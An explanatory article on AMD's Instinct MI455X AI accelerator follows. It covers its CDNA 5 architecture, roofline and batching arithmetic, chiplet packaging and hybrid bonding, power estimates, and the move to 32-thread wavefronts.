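# AMD Instinct MI455X: the CDNA 5 architecture and its specifications

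## What the MI455X is and how to read its specifications

The AMD Instinct MI455X is a processor for training and running large AI models in data centers. AMD launched it on 23 July 2026 as its first chip with the CDNA 5 architecture. It succeeds the MI355X of 2025. On its product page, AMD says the chip is designed specifically for Helios, a rack that joins 72 of them, and lists its uses as inference (running a finished model), training and fine-tuning. In its launch release, AMD (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the customers.

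AMD calls the MI455X a graphics processing unit (GPU), a name left over from chips built for graphics. The product page lists no support for Vulkan, a common programming interface for graphics, but the MI455X keeps the basic design of a graphics chip, in which many simple arithmetic units carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once.

### Matrix multiplication, prompts and tokens

To the hardware, a language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then goes through the model layer by layer, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying it by matrices of weights. To calculate each number in the result, the chip multiplies each weight in a row of the matrix by the matching number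 in the vector and adds up the products. For example, a row containing 2 and 3 multiplied by a vector containing 4 and 5 gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23.

Each weight therefore requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about two trillion operations per token, consistent with the "trillions of computations" in AMD's CDNA 5 white paper. The sums for different rows do not depend on one another, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at the same time.

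Running a model has two phases, which use the chip differently. In the first, the chip processes the user's prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start. It can fetch a block of weights from memory once and apply it to every token, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. The speed of the arithmetic units therefore limits how fast this phase runs.

The model generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. For a single user, the chip has to fetch every weight the model uses, do two operations with it, and fetch it again for the next token. The arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting, so the speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the memory can deliver.

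An example using the MI455X's figures shows how lopsided this is. A hypothetical model with 400 billion 4-bit weights, all used for every token, takes up 200 GB. At the chip's peak bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s, reading the weights once takes 8.6 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 116 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token, 0.8 trillion operations, takes 20 microseconds at the peak 4-bit rate. With a 10,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, at 0.2 seconds compared with the same 8.6 milliseconds.

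Training is more like prompt reading, because the text is known in advance and the chip processes thousands of tokens together. The chip also has to calculate how each weight should change, so training takes roughly six operations per weight per token instead of two.

### The roofline rule

Engineers put the two limits into one formula, the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009:

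attainable rate = min(peak FLOPS, bandwidth × operations per byte)

FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, and one PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS. "Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a workload does for each byte the chip moves to or from memory. On a graph, the attainable rate rises in a straight line as operations per byte increase, then stays flat at the peak, so the line is shaped like a roof.

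For the MI455X, the corner of the roof is at 40.26 PFLOPS ÷ 23.3 TB/s, or about 1,728 operations per byte. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and requires two operations per token, so each token that shares a fetch of the weights adds four operations per byte. The chip therefore needs about 432 tokens per fetch to reach its peak 4-bit rate. (The match with its 432 GB of memory is a coincidence.) The table applies the formula to smaller and larger groups of tokens, counting only weight traffic.

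| Tokens sharing one fetch | Operations per byte | Attainable rate | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.09 PFLOPS | 0.2% |
| 32 | 128 | 3.0 PFLOPS | 7% |
| 256 | 1,024 | 23.9 PFLOPS | 59% |
| 432 | 1,728 | 40.3 PFLOPS | 100% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 40.3 PFLOPS | 100% |

This is why operators serve many users in one batch. If 100 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch the weights once and produce all 100 tokens.

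Batching has limits because each conversation has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far. The chip has to read that cache for every new token. Users cannot share caches as they share the weights, so the memory traffic and space that caches need both grow with the batch. If weights and caches together fill all 432 GB and the chip reads everything once per step, a step takes at least 18.5 milliseconds, and each conversation gets at most about 54 tokens per second, unless a method produces several tokens per pass. The same calculation for the MI355X, with 288 GB at 8 TB/s, gives 36 milliseconds and about 28 tokens per second.

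Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. They divide many of their weights into groups, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic, but it also means that each expert processes only part of the batch. If each token uses one sixteenth of the experts and the tokens spread evenly, a batch of 432 leaves only 27 tokens for each expert. The chip would need a batch of about 6,900 to reach the point where memory bandwidth no longer limits its speed. AMD acknowledges in the white paper that such models change the usual relationship between computation and memory bandwidth.

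AMD also writes there that memory capacity, bandwidth and data movement increasingly constrain AI workloads, more than raw compute does. Yet from the MI355X to the MI455X, it raised peak 4-bit arithmetic fourfold and bandwidth only about 2.9-fold. Software now has to perform 1,728 operations per byte of memory traffic to keep the arithmetic units busy, up from roughly 1,260. Long prompts, training and large batches stand to gain most from the new chip. If the model fits on one chip, answers to a single user speed up by about as much as bandwidth grew.

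### What the peak figures leave out

AMD labels the arithmetic rates in its white paper "peak theoretical", and they are calculated by multiplication rather than measured. The chip has 256 active work group processors (WGPs), its basic compute blocks, and a maximum clock of 2.4 GHz. Dividing 40.26 PFLOPS by those two numbers gives 65,536 (2^16) operations per WGP in each clock cycle. To reach the peak, every WGP would have to do that many operations in every cycle at the maximum clock.

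The headline figure also applies only to matrix multiplication in 4-bit numbers. The peak matrix rate for 16-bit numbers is 5 PFLOPS. Other operations run on the chip's vector units, where the 16-bit peak is 315 TFLOPS (0.315 PFLOPS), less than a hundredth of the headline figure.

A sustained rate is the rate a real program achieves over time. It is lower than the peak because units wait for data or for one another, matrices do not divide evenly among the WGPs, and there are gaps between one piece of work and the next. AMD says it has shortened those gaps in CDNA 5 by reworking the command processor, which hands out the work.

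AMD's projections for the MI430X, a sister chip for scientific computing, give a sense of how far achieved performance usually falls below peak. Peddie (2026), in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, calculated that AMD expects about 66% of peak arithmetic on HPL, a benchmark that solves large systems of linear equations, and about 86% of peak bandwidth on the memory test BabelStream. These projections are better read as optimistic than typical, because they rest on engineering models and both tests suit the hardware unusually well.

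A quoted rate can also double because it assumes sparsity. A dense rate counts a multiplication for every value. A sparse rate assumes that half of the values in one matrix are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the hardware skip them, and counts the skipped multiplications as if they had been done. Ordinary models don't have this pattern unless someone has pruned them to fit it. AMD's product page lists 5 PFLOPS for 16-bit matrices and 10.1 PFLOPS "with structured sparsity". For the 4-, 6- and 8-bit MX formats, in which a block of values shares one scale factor, it lists one rate each and no separate sparse rate, so the 40.3 PFLOPS figure appears to be dense.

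CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports that AMD promised 40 PFLOPS at 4 bits and 20 at 8 bits, double the MI355X's rates. In the white paper, the same rates are four times the MI355X's. This discrepancy may come from confusion between the two kinds of rate. A comparison with the MI355X's sparse rates would account for the factor of two, though CRN does not give the basis of its figure.

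Chipmakers often add both directions together when they state the bandwidth between chips. AMD does this in its 3.6 TB/s figure for scale-up bandwidth, which is the bandwidth within a group of GPUs that share memory. The MI455X has 36 links to other GPUs, and each carries 400 Gbit/s each way, for a total of 14,400 Gbit/s, or 1.8 TB/s, in each direction. A GPU that is only sending data therefore gets half of AMD's figure. Reads or writes alone can use the full 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, because they take turns on the same wires.

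### From preview to launch

AMD first previewed the chip at its Advancing AI event in June 2025, under the series name MI400. CRN reported 432 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s. That month, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in the newsletter SemiAnalysis that the MI355X was not a rack-scale product, but that the MI400 could be the first AMD design to compete with Nvidia's at that scale. The name MI455X was public by AMD's Financial Analyst Day later that year, as Mujtaba reported in *AMD All-Set To Battle NVIDIA's AI Dominance With Instinct MI400*.

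AMD gave figures for the whole rack at the CES trade show in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* put the rack's memory bandwidth at 1.4 PB/s, or about 19.4 TB/s for each of its 72 GPUs, which is consistent with the preview. By the launch in July, the bandwidth per GPU had risen to 23.3 TB/s, 19% above the preview, while the memory capacity and the rounded compute rates had not changed. Articles from before the launch are therefore out of date on bandwidth. AMD presented the architecture in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers.

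### The MI400 family

The MI430X is the MI455X's counterpart for scientific computing. Simulations of climate or molecules often need FP64, a 64-bit number format with about 16 significant decimal digits. The MI455X has almost no hardware for FP64 and peaks at 5 TFLOPS, compared with 288 TFLOPS for the MI430X. The MI430X has lower AI throughput, however, reaching only 9.2 PFLOPS at 4 bits. Both chips have 432 GB of memory. AMD's series page lists the MI430X's bandwidth as 2.3 TB/s, almost certainly a misprint for the 23.3 TB/s that Peddie reports. In *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, ServeTheHome expects AMD to pair new compute dies with the MI455X's base dies, and dates the MI430X to the first half of 2027.

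In January the family had a third member, the MI440X. Tom's Hardware described it as a chip for ordinary company data centers, with eight of them in a standard server that would need no new power supply or cooling. At the July launch, AMD (2026) named only the MI455X and the MI430X as members of the family. The name MI440X still appears in an image label in AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, but AMD does not appear to have said whether it canceled, postponed or renamed the chip.

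On 12 November 2026, AMD added a different third member to the family, the MI450X. It has 288 GB of memory but the same compute, bandwidth and links as the MI455X, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026). It goes into the same Helios rack, so it does not replace the MI440X in ordinary servers. Peddie also writes that the MI450X has eight memory stacks, compared with twelve in the MI455X. That is hard to reconcile with equal bandwidth, because each data pin would have to run at about 11.4 Gbit/s, compared with 7.6 Gbit/s in the MI455X. Twelve stacks of 24 GB would give the same capacity at the existing pin speed.

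### Headline figures

The figures for the MI455X come from AMD's white paper and product page. Arithmetic rates are peak rates without sparsity.

| Specification | MI455X |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 2 nm and 3 nm |
| Transistors | 320 billion |
| Active WGPs | 256 |
| Peak clock | 2.4 GHz |
| Peak 4-bit rate (MXFP4) | 40.3 PFLOPS |
| Peak 8-bit rate (FP8, MXFP8) | 20.1 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 432 GB HBM4 |
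| Peak memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.6 TB/s |

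## The package: chiplets, process nodes, stacking and power

A lithography machine prints circuits onto a silicon wafer one field at a time. The largest field it can print, the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts the MI455X's logic silicon at 3,470 mm², about four times that limit. AMD therefore divides the processor into twelve dies, separate pieces of silicon also called chiplets. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes these dies and joins them in one package with twelve stacks of memory.

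### The dies and where they sit

Two fabric and cache dies (FCDs) lie end to end in the middle of the package. Each is close to the reticle limit in size and holds 96 MB of L2 cache, the controllers for half of the memory, and the fabric, which is the wiring that carries data between the other dies. On top of each FCD sit four accelerator complex dies (XCDs), which have 32 active WGPs each and together provide half of the chip's computing power.

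Each FCD has six HBM4 memory stacks beside it, three along each of its two long sides. According to Shan and colleagues, those sides are 32 mm long. The base dies of the MI300X, AMD's 2023 accelerator, had 29 mm sides, which left no room for a third stack. The extra 3 mm matters because a memory stack needs a short, very wide connection to its controller, so it has to sit right beside the die it serves.

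The two I/O dies (IODs) are at the outer ends, one next to each FCD, and contain the circuits that drive signals out of the package. In AMD's floor plan, one IOD connects to other GPUs and the other to the host processor and network cards. Shan and colleagues report that the two dies are nevertheless identical. Each has 72 lanes that can run several protocols, so AMD had to design only one die for both jobs.

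In the older MI355X, AMD used the name IOD for each of the two base dies under the XCDs, which combine cache, memory controllers and external links. For the MI455X, AMD moved the external links to separate dies and renamed the base dies FCDs. This leaves more of the base die for cache and memory connections. It also lets AMD replace one kind of die and keep the rest, as ServeTheHome expects it to do for the MI430X.

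### Why only the compute dies use N2

TSMC makes the XCDs with its N2 process, and the FCDs and IODs with N3P, a performance-tuned version of its 3 nm process. One sentence of AMD's white paper says "MID" where the paper's diagram shows IODs, but at Hot Chips AMD listed the I/O dies under N3P. Labels such as "2 nm" and "3 nm" identify a manufacturing generation and do not measure any part of the transistor.

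N2 also changes the transistor's shape. A transistor is a switch in which an electrode, the gate, controls the current through a channel. In N3P, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In N2, the gate surrounds the channel completely, so it controls the current better and less leaks through when the switch is off. Even a tiny leak in each transistor wastes a lot of power on a chip with hundreds of billions of them. ServeTheHome names lower leakage as the main benefit of N2 for the MI455X besides density.

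Cache shrinks much less than arithmetic circuits do on the new process. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), a roundup of a chip-design conference, gives figures from the chip company MediaTek for the change from TSMC's N5 process to N2, two generations later. Logic circuits shrank in area by 40%, a fast eight-transistor cache cell by 18%, and a six-transistor cell by only 2%. A company that moved a large cache to N2 would therefore pay for newer, more expensive wafers and save little area.

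In its CDNA 4 white paper, AMD explained that it kept the MI355X's base dies on N6, an older and cheaper process, because cache and interconnect do not benefit fully from the latest ones. The CDNA 5 white paper gives no explicit reason for the split, but the same reasoning fits. The IODs benefit even less from a newer process, because circuits that drive signals through long copper wires have to be a certain size.

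A likely reason AMD moved the base dies (FCDs) from N6 to N3P is that they now hold the L2 cache. In the MI355X, each XCD has its own L2 cache, made in N3P. In the MI455X, the L2 cache in the FCDs has to serve four XCDs at once, and N6 circuits would probably have been too slow or used too much power.

### Spare work group processors

Shan and colleagues write that AMD is the first company to ship 2 nm silicon for data centers, in the MI455X and its new server processor, codenamed Venice. A new process usually produces more defects than a mature one, so AMD builds more WGPs than it needs. Each XCD contains two groups of WGPs, called shader engines. Rißka reports in *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt* that AMD builds 17 WGPs in each engine and switches one off to improve yield, the share of dies that it can sell. Chips and Cheese gives the same count in *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026), with 34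 WGPs per XCD, two of them disabled. The whole package has 272 WGPs, of which 256 are active.

Suppose, for illustration, that each WGP has a 98% chance of working, independently of the others. An XCD with exactly 32 WGPs would work only if all of them did, which has a 52% chance (0.98^32). With 17 WGPs in each of the two engines, each engine has one spare. The chance that at least 16 of the 17 work is 96% for one engine and 91% for both. AMD would get about 1.7 times as many usable XCDs from each batch, with 6% more WGPs on each XCD.

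The spare WGPs cannot make up for a defect in a die's shared circuits, such as the logic that distributes work. AMD disables one WGP per engine even when all 17 are functional, so that every MI455X has the same specifications.

Each XCD in the MI355X has 36 compute units and uses 32, so one in nine is a spare, compared with one in 17 in the MI455X. AMD may have included proportionally fewer spares in the MI455X because it expected N2 to yield well, or because it found spares too expensive now that each block is larger and does more.

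### Hybrid bonding: stacking the XCDs

TSMC attaches the XCDs to the FCDs with SoIC-X, its hybrid bonding process, which joins copper to copper without solder. TSMC first coats the facing surfaces with a glass-like insulator, sets small copper pads into it, and polishes the surfaces almost perfectly flat. It then places each XCD on its FCD so that the pads line up, and the insulating surfaces stick together on contact. Finally, TSMC heats the stack, and the copper expands until the facing pads touch and fuse.

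Because there is no solder to spread sideways and cause short circuits, the pads can be much closer together. According to SemiWiki's *TSMC Brings Packaging Center Stage with Silicon*, TSMC's solder-based stacking process has a pitch (the distance from one connection to the next) of 16 micrometers at best. SoIC-X started at 9 micrometers and has since reached 6 in production. On a square grid, this works out as follows:

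| Method | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder microbumps (SoIC-P) | 16 µm | 3,900 |
| SoIC-X, first version | 9 µm | 12,300 |
| SoIC-X, later version | 6 µm | 27,800 |

AMD's white paper does not give the MI455X's pitch. Either SoIC-X pitch provides enough connections for the XCDs to use a cache on another die much like one of their own. The connections are also very short, so moving each bit takes less energy.

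Measurements from an experimental Intel chip provide some evidence for these benefits. Ahmad and colleagues describe the M3DProc, in which Intel bonded two dies at a 9-micrometer pitch and ran a data network through both. Intel measured lower latency and almost 40% higher throughput in the three-dimensional network than in a flat one, and found that crossing the bond barely affected energy efficiency. Intel used its own bonding process and a much smaller design, so these figures do not apply to the MI455X.

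TSMC cannot take a bonded stack apart, so if one XCD is faulty, the FCD and the three good XCDs on it are lost too. In the made-up example above, where 91% of XCDs work, eight untested XCDs would all be good only 48% of the time, so manufacturers test dies before stacking them. The polished surfaces must also be clean, because a speck of dust between them can hold them apart over an area much larger than the speck.

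Stacking also makes it harder to supply power and remove heat. Current reaches the XCDs through the FCD, in vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias. Heat from the FCD must pass through the XCDs to reach the cooling plate, although this arrangement does put the XCDs, the hottest dies, closest to the coolant. ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) names power delivery and cooling as challenges of the design.

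### CoWoS-L: joining the stacks side by side

The two bonded stacks must still connect to each other, the memory and the IODs. Ordinary circuit-board material cannot hold wires fine enough for this, so TSMC puts a layer called an interposer under all the dies. The process is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

In an older variant, CoWoS-S, the interposer is one large piece of silicon. Silicon can carry very fine wires, but the interposer has the same reticle limit as any other die. To exceed it, the manufacturer has to print several fields and align their wires exactly at the seams. Rißka writes that AMD moved from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L because the newer variant can be made much larger.

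For CoWoS-L, TSMC makes small silicon bridges that contain only the fine wiring and embeds them in an organic (plastic-based) interposer where two dies will meet. It then mounts the bonded stacks, the IODs and the memory on top with tiny solder bumps, so that the edges of neighboring dies rest on the same bridge. Signals between neighboring dies go through the bridge, while power and signals that leave the package go through coarser copper wiring in the organic material. Finally, TSMC attaches the assembly to a substrate, the small circuit board that forms the bottom of the package.

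Shan and colleagues put the area of the MI455X assembly, including memory, at 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 mm², and call it the largest CoWoS-L module in shipment. Their figure of 3,470 mm² is the total area of the logic dies alone, counting both the XCDs and the FCDs beneath them. A packaging roadmap presented at SWTest (2026), a chip-testing conference, also shows a 5.5-reticle interposer with twelve HBM4 stacks, and appears to give the finished package size as 85 by 110 mm.

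The main mechanical danger at this size is warping. Silicon and organic material expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the assembly and crack solder bumps or pull them off their pads. TSMC says it has this under control, with a yield above 98% for its 5.5-reticle CoWoS, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026). That figure is for the packaging technology, not the MI455X. Even a 2% loss is expensive, because each failed package can waste twelve logic dies and 432 GB of memory.

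### Are the bridges active?

The bridges in earlier CoWoS-L packages were passive, with wires and capacitors but no transistors. Shan and colleagues believe the MI455X is the first known product with active bridges, which contain circuits that refresh a signal halfway along its path.

TSMC described such a bridge at the ISSCC conference in February 2026. A signal weakens and blurs as it travels along a fine wire. In TSMC's circuit, a capacitor lets through only the signal's edges, where the voltage jumps up or down. An amplifier then rebuilds a clean signal from those edges, holding each voltage level until the next edge arrives.

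Because the bridge contains repeaters, the transmitters and receivers on the expensive dies above it can be smaller. TSMC reduced the depth of this circuitry, measured inward from the edge of the die, from 1,043 to 850 micrometers. The link ran at 32 Gbit/s per wire and used 0.36 picojoules per bit, including 0.07 for the repeater. Chips and Cheese put the link between the two FCDs at about 14 TB/s. If that link worked like TSMC's, it would use about 40 W at full load, including 8 W in the repeaters.

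The evidence that AMD uses these bridges is that the MI455X has the same layout as TSMC's test package, with two large dies connected to each other, two I/O dies and twelve HBM4 stacks. Ahmad and colleagues pointed this out in April, and Shan and colleagues concluded from it in July that AMD ships the technology.

The match is too specific to be a coincidence, so TSMC probably developed the bridge with AMD's chip in mind. But TSMC could have tested an active bridge in this layout and still used passive ones in the product. Both articles also come from SemiAnalysis, so the second does not independently confirm the first. AMD mentions CoWoS-L in its white paper but not active bridges, and does not appear to have confirmed them elsewhere.

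### What changed from the MI355X

The MI455X takes its basic arrangement of eight XCDs on two base dies from the MI355X. The earlier MI300X had four base dies. Ahmad and colleagues report that AMD reduced the number because fewer dies need less area for links between them, data arrives sooner, and the power saved could go to the compute dies.

| | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8 XCDs, N3P | 8 XCDs, N2 |
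| Base dies | 2 IODs, N6 | 2 FCDs, N3P |
| Separate I/O dies | None | 2 IODs, N3P |
| Memory stacks | 8 HBM3E | 12 HBM4 |
| Compute blocks built | 288 compute units | 272 WGPs |
| Compute blocks active | 256 | 256 |
| Transistors | 185 billion | 320 billion |
| Maximum power | 1.4 kW | Not published |

The MI455X has 73% more transistors than the MI355X. ServeTheHome credits the additional transistors with much of the gain in throughput, but they cannot account for all of it, because the peak 4-bit rate quadrupled. AMD also devoted more of the chip's capability to low-precision matrix arithmetic, while the peak 64-bit rate fell from 78.6 TFLOPS to 5 TFLOPS.

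### The half-size version reported for Meta

Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders are for a cut-down MI455X with four XCDs instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of twelve. Each stack has eight layers of memory instead of twelve. If each layer still holds 3 GB, the package has 144 GB, a third of the standard amount. At the same clock and memory speeds, it would have half the arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth of the standard MI455X.

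These numbers match one FCD with everything attached to it, so AMD may have been able to build the part from existing dies. But SemiAnalysis does not describe the base die, and its report is the only source for the variant. The part is not among the three MI400 products that Peddie listed in November. It also differs from the MI450X, which has the same compute as the MI455X but less memory.

According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's infrastructure teams chose the smaller chip for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements that each user sees. These systems depend more on the host processor than language models do, and smaller GPUs mean more host processing per unit of GPU arithmetic. Nvidia made a variant of an earlier rack for Meta on the same principle.

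Shan and colleagues think Meta was wrong to choose the half-size chip. Meta made the decision before it set up TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models. According to Shan and colleagues, TBD Lab does not want the chip because a rack of them falls well short of Nvidia's Rubin in compute and memory. They urge AMD to persuade Meta to take the full version, which they expect to be competitive.

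### Power and cooling

AMD published no power figure for the MI455X at launch and does not appear to have published one since. In August, its product page listed direct liquid cooling but no wattage, and ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk that month doesn't include one either.

The power of a full Helios rack gives an upper bound on the power of each GPU. AMD says the cooling system has to remove up to 245 kW of heat, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*. Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit*, a reference design for data centers with Helios racks, has almost the same limit, 246 kW. Dividing 245 kW by the rack's 72 GPUs gives 3.4 kW each. Each GPU must use less than that, because the total also covers 18 host processors, 12 switches, the network cards and power conversion losses.

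ServeTheHome estimates that each GPU uses more than 2 kW, reasoning that GPUs take most of the rack's power. But a bare majority would be only 1.7 kW per GPU. At 2 kW each, the GPUs would use 144 kW, or 59% of the rack's total, leaving 101 kW for everything else. That seems like a lot, so each GPU could use well over 2 kW. If the other equipment used 60 kW, for example, each GPU would have about 2.6 kW.

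The MI355X uses up to 1.4 kW. The MI455X has four times the peak 4-bit rate, so it would do 2.8 times as much peak arithmetic per watt at 2 kW and 1.6 times as much at the upper bound of 3.4 kW. At Hot Chips, AMD estimated a 2.4-fold gain in AI energy efficiency. This would imply a GPU power of about 2.3 kW if AMD was comparing peak 4-bit arithmetic per watt with the MI355X. But ServeTheHome does not give the basis of the estimate, and AMD may have calculated it for whole racks.

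Power on this scale requires very large currents. Helios supplies its trays at 50 volts, so a full rack draws about 4,900 amperes through its busbar, the metal bar that distributes the power. AMD cools the busbar with liquid. Converters near the GPU reduce the voltage to the much lower level the transistors need. If the dies ran at 0.8 volts, a typical value for modern processors, a single 2 kW package would draw 2,500 amperes.

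AMD lists only liquid cooling for the MI455X and specifies a coolant flow of 385 liters per minute for the rack. At that flow, plain water would warm by about 9°C as it carried away 245 kW. Data centers without liquid cooling could still buy the previous generation's air-cooled MI350X, which uses 1 kW.

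## How a work group processor executes instructions

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices or computes one step of a model's layer. It consists of many threads, which carry out the same instructions on different data. The hardware groups threads into wavefronts, and all threads in a wavefront execute each instruction together. In CDNA 5, AMD cut the wavefront from 64 threads to 32 and redesigned the arithmetic units to match.

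### One addition in both designs

Suppose a kernel adds two long lists of numbers, and each thread adds one pair. In the MI355X, the instruction goes to a vector unit with 16 lanes, each of which can take in one thread per clock cycle. A wavefront has 64 threads, so the unit takes in threads 0 to 15 in the first cycle, threads 16 to 31 in the second, and the last 16 in the fourth. It can't start another instruction until then. In the MI455X, the vector unit has 32 lanes and the wavefront has 32 threads, so they all enter in one cycle.

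| | MI355X (CDNA 4) | MI455X (CDNA 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Threads per wavefront | 64 | 32 |
| Lanes per vector unit | 16 | 32 |
| Cycles to start one instruction | 4 | 1 |
| Vector units per compute block | 4 | 4 |
| Lanes per compute block | 64 | 128 |

A wavefront can move on to its next instruction after one cycle instead of four, but the MI455X needs two wavefronts to cover the same 64 threads, so throughput doubles rather than quadruples. The shorter wait between instructions helps most when a kernel has too few wavefronts to keep the hardware busy.

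The unit can start another instruction after one cycle, but the result can take longer to be ready. AMD says in its white paper that the narrower wavefront reduces instruction latency, but doesn't give the number of cycles. ServeTheHome links the old four-cycle delay to time to first token, the wait before a model starts to answer. This delay probably matters little for long prompts, which supply plenty of other wavefronts and spend most of their time in the matrix units.

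Narrower wavefronts also lose less time when threads take different branches. If an "if" condition is true for some threads in a wavefront and false for others, the hardware runs both branches in turn, switching off the lanes that aren't on the current branch. A single thread can therefore delay its whole wavefront. Suppose each thread has a 1% chance of needing a slow branch, independently of the others. A 64-thread wavefront then has a 47% chance of running that branch, and a 32-thread wavefront has a 28% chance. Across the whole kernel, lanes spend about 42% less time on the slow branch with 32-thread wavefronts.

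Small or awkwardly sized jobs also fit better in 32-thread wavefronts. A job with 96 threads fills three of them exactly, but it would need two 64-thread wavefronts and leave a quarter of the places empty. AMD says the smaller size also makes it easier to fit the tiles, or blocks, that software divides a matrix into.

### Why the older design lasted

The MI355X's 16-lane units date from Graphics Core Next (GCN), an architecture that AMD introduced for graphics cards in 2012. AMD developed GCN through several generations up to Vega in 2017, then based its data-center line, CDNA, on Vega. AMD builds its GPU compiler on LLVM, an open-source compiler project. LLVM's *User Guide for AMDGPU Backend* still lists every Instinct chip from the MI100 to the MI300X under the heading "GFX9 (Vega)", along with the MI355X's target, gfx950.

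GCN needed relatively little control circuitry. A compute unit had four vector units, and its scheduler issued an instruction to one of them per cycle. Each unit was ready for another instruction when its turn came again four cycles later, so one vector instruction per cycle was enough to keep all 64 lanes busy. The four-cycle interval also gave the hardware time to fetch a wavefront's next instruction. A WGP has twice as many lanes, 128, but has to start four instructions per cycle to keep them busy.

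This worked well as long as software could supply enough similar threads. Graphics software often could not, and in 2019 AMD moved its graphics chips to RDNA, a new architecture with 32-thread wavefronts and 32-lane units. AMD kept GCN in the data center for another seven years, which ServeTheHome calls surprisingly long.

AMD does not appear to have explained the delay. One likely reason is that large matrix multiplications are regular, so they fill wide wavefronts easily and rarely branch. They also run mostly on the matrix units, which AMD could improve without replacing the rest of GCN. And each year customers had more software tuned for 64-thread wavefronts, which made a change harder.

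### One block or two compute units?

AMD writes in its white paper that it replaced the 32 active compute units on each XCD with an equal number of WGPs. XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* contradicts AMD's documents by describing each WGP as a pair of compute units, as in RDNA. That would give the MI455X 512 compute units.

LLVM's *[AMDGPU] Document GFX12 Memory Model* (2024), which covers the RDNA 4 graphics chips, describes several compute units inside each WGP, and software can confine a group of threads to one of them. For the MI455X's compiler target, gfx1250, Mekhanoshin (2025), in *[AMDGPU] Update gfx1250 documentation. NFC*, describes four 32-lane vector units directly inside the WGP, with no compute units in between. LLVM's guide also lists no gfx1250 option for turning that confinement on or off.

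For software, a WGP is therefore one block. The hardware still partly reflects the old division, because the four vector units form two pairs, each with its own queue for requests to the WGP's local memory. The compiler also still uses the label "SCOPE_CU" for operations limited to one WGP. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* suggests that AMD uses "WGP" and "CU" interchangeably and that the physical change may be small.

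### Scalar and transcendental units

A WGP has four scalar units alongside its four vector units. The scalar units handle values that are the same for a whole wavefront. For example, if all 32 threads are on the same pass through a loop, a scalar unit can update the loop counter once instead of having 32 lanes calculate the same number. Scalar units also calculate memory addresses that all the threads share and decide branches that all the threads take together.

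Transcendental units calculate functions such as exponentials, logarithms and sines. Language models need exponentials for softmax, the step in which a model turns scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to one. AMD doubled the rate of these units from the MI355X. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, AMD had already doubled the rate in the previous generation to speed up softmax.

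Even so, the matrix units gained more, with their peak 8-bit rate quadrupling. A hypothetical kernel might spend 80% of its time on 8-bit matrix multiplication and 20% on exponentials, with no overlap. On the MI455X, the multiplication would take 20% of the original total time and the exponentials 10%, so the exponentials' share would rise from a fifth to a third. Overlapping the two can hide some of the time spent on exponentials. AMD's architects told StorageReview that the vector units can start new instructions while earlier ones that take several cycles are still finishing.

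AMD also added an instruction for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which many neural networks use to set how strongly a unit responds to its input. Without it, software can compute tanh(x) as 1 − 2/(e^(2x) + 1), which takes about five instructions, two of them transcendental (the exponential and the division). Chips and Cheese found that the compiler lists a latency of 8 cycles for 32-bit transcendental instructions on gfx1250, compared with 9 on RDNA 4.

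The vector units can now calculate directly in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with less precision. Developers train and store many models in BF16. Earlier Instinct chips supported it in their matrix units, but the vector units had to convert the numbers to another format and convert the results back. The vector units also run a new instruction, which AMD describes in a blog post, that expands compressed 4-bit values just before a matrix multiplication.

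### Where 315 TFLOPS comes from

AMD lists a peak of 315 TFLOPS for vector arithmetic in 32-bit numbers (FP32). The figure follows from the structure of the chip:

256 WGPs × 4 vector units × 32 lanes × 2 × 2 × 2.4 GHz = 314.6 TFLOPS

One factor of two comes from the fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chipmakers count it as two operations. The other factor of two comes from each lane handling two such calculations at once.

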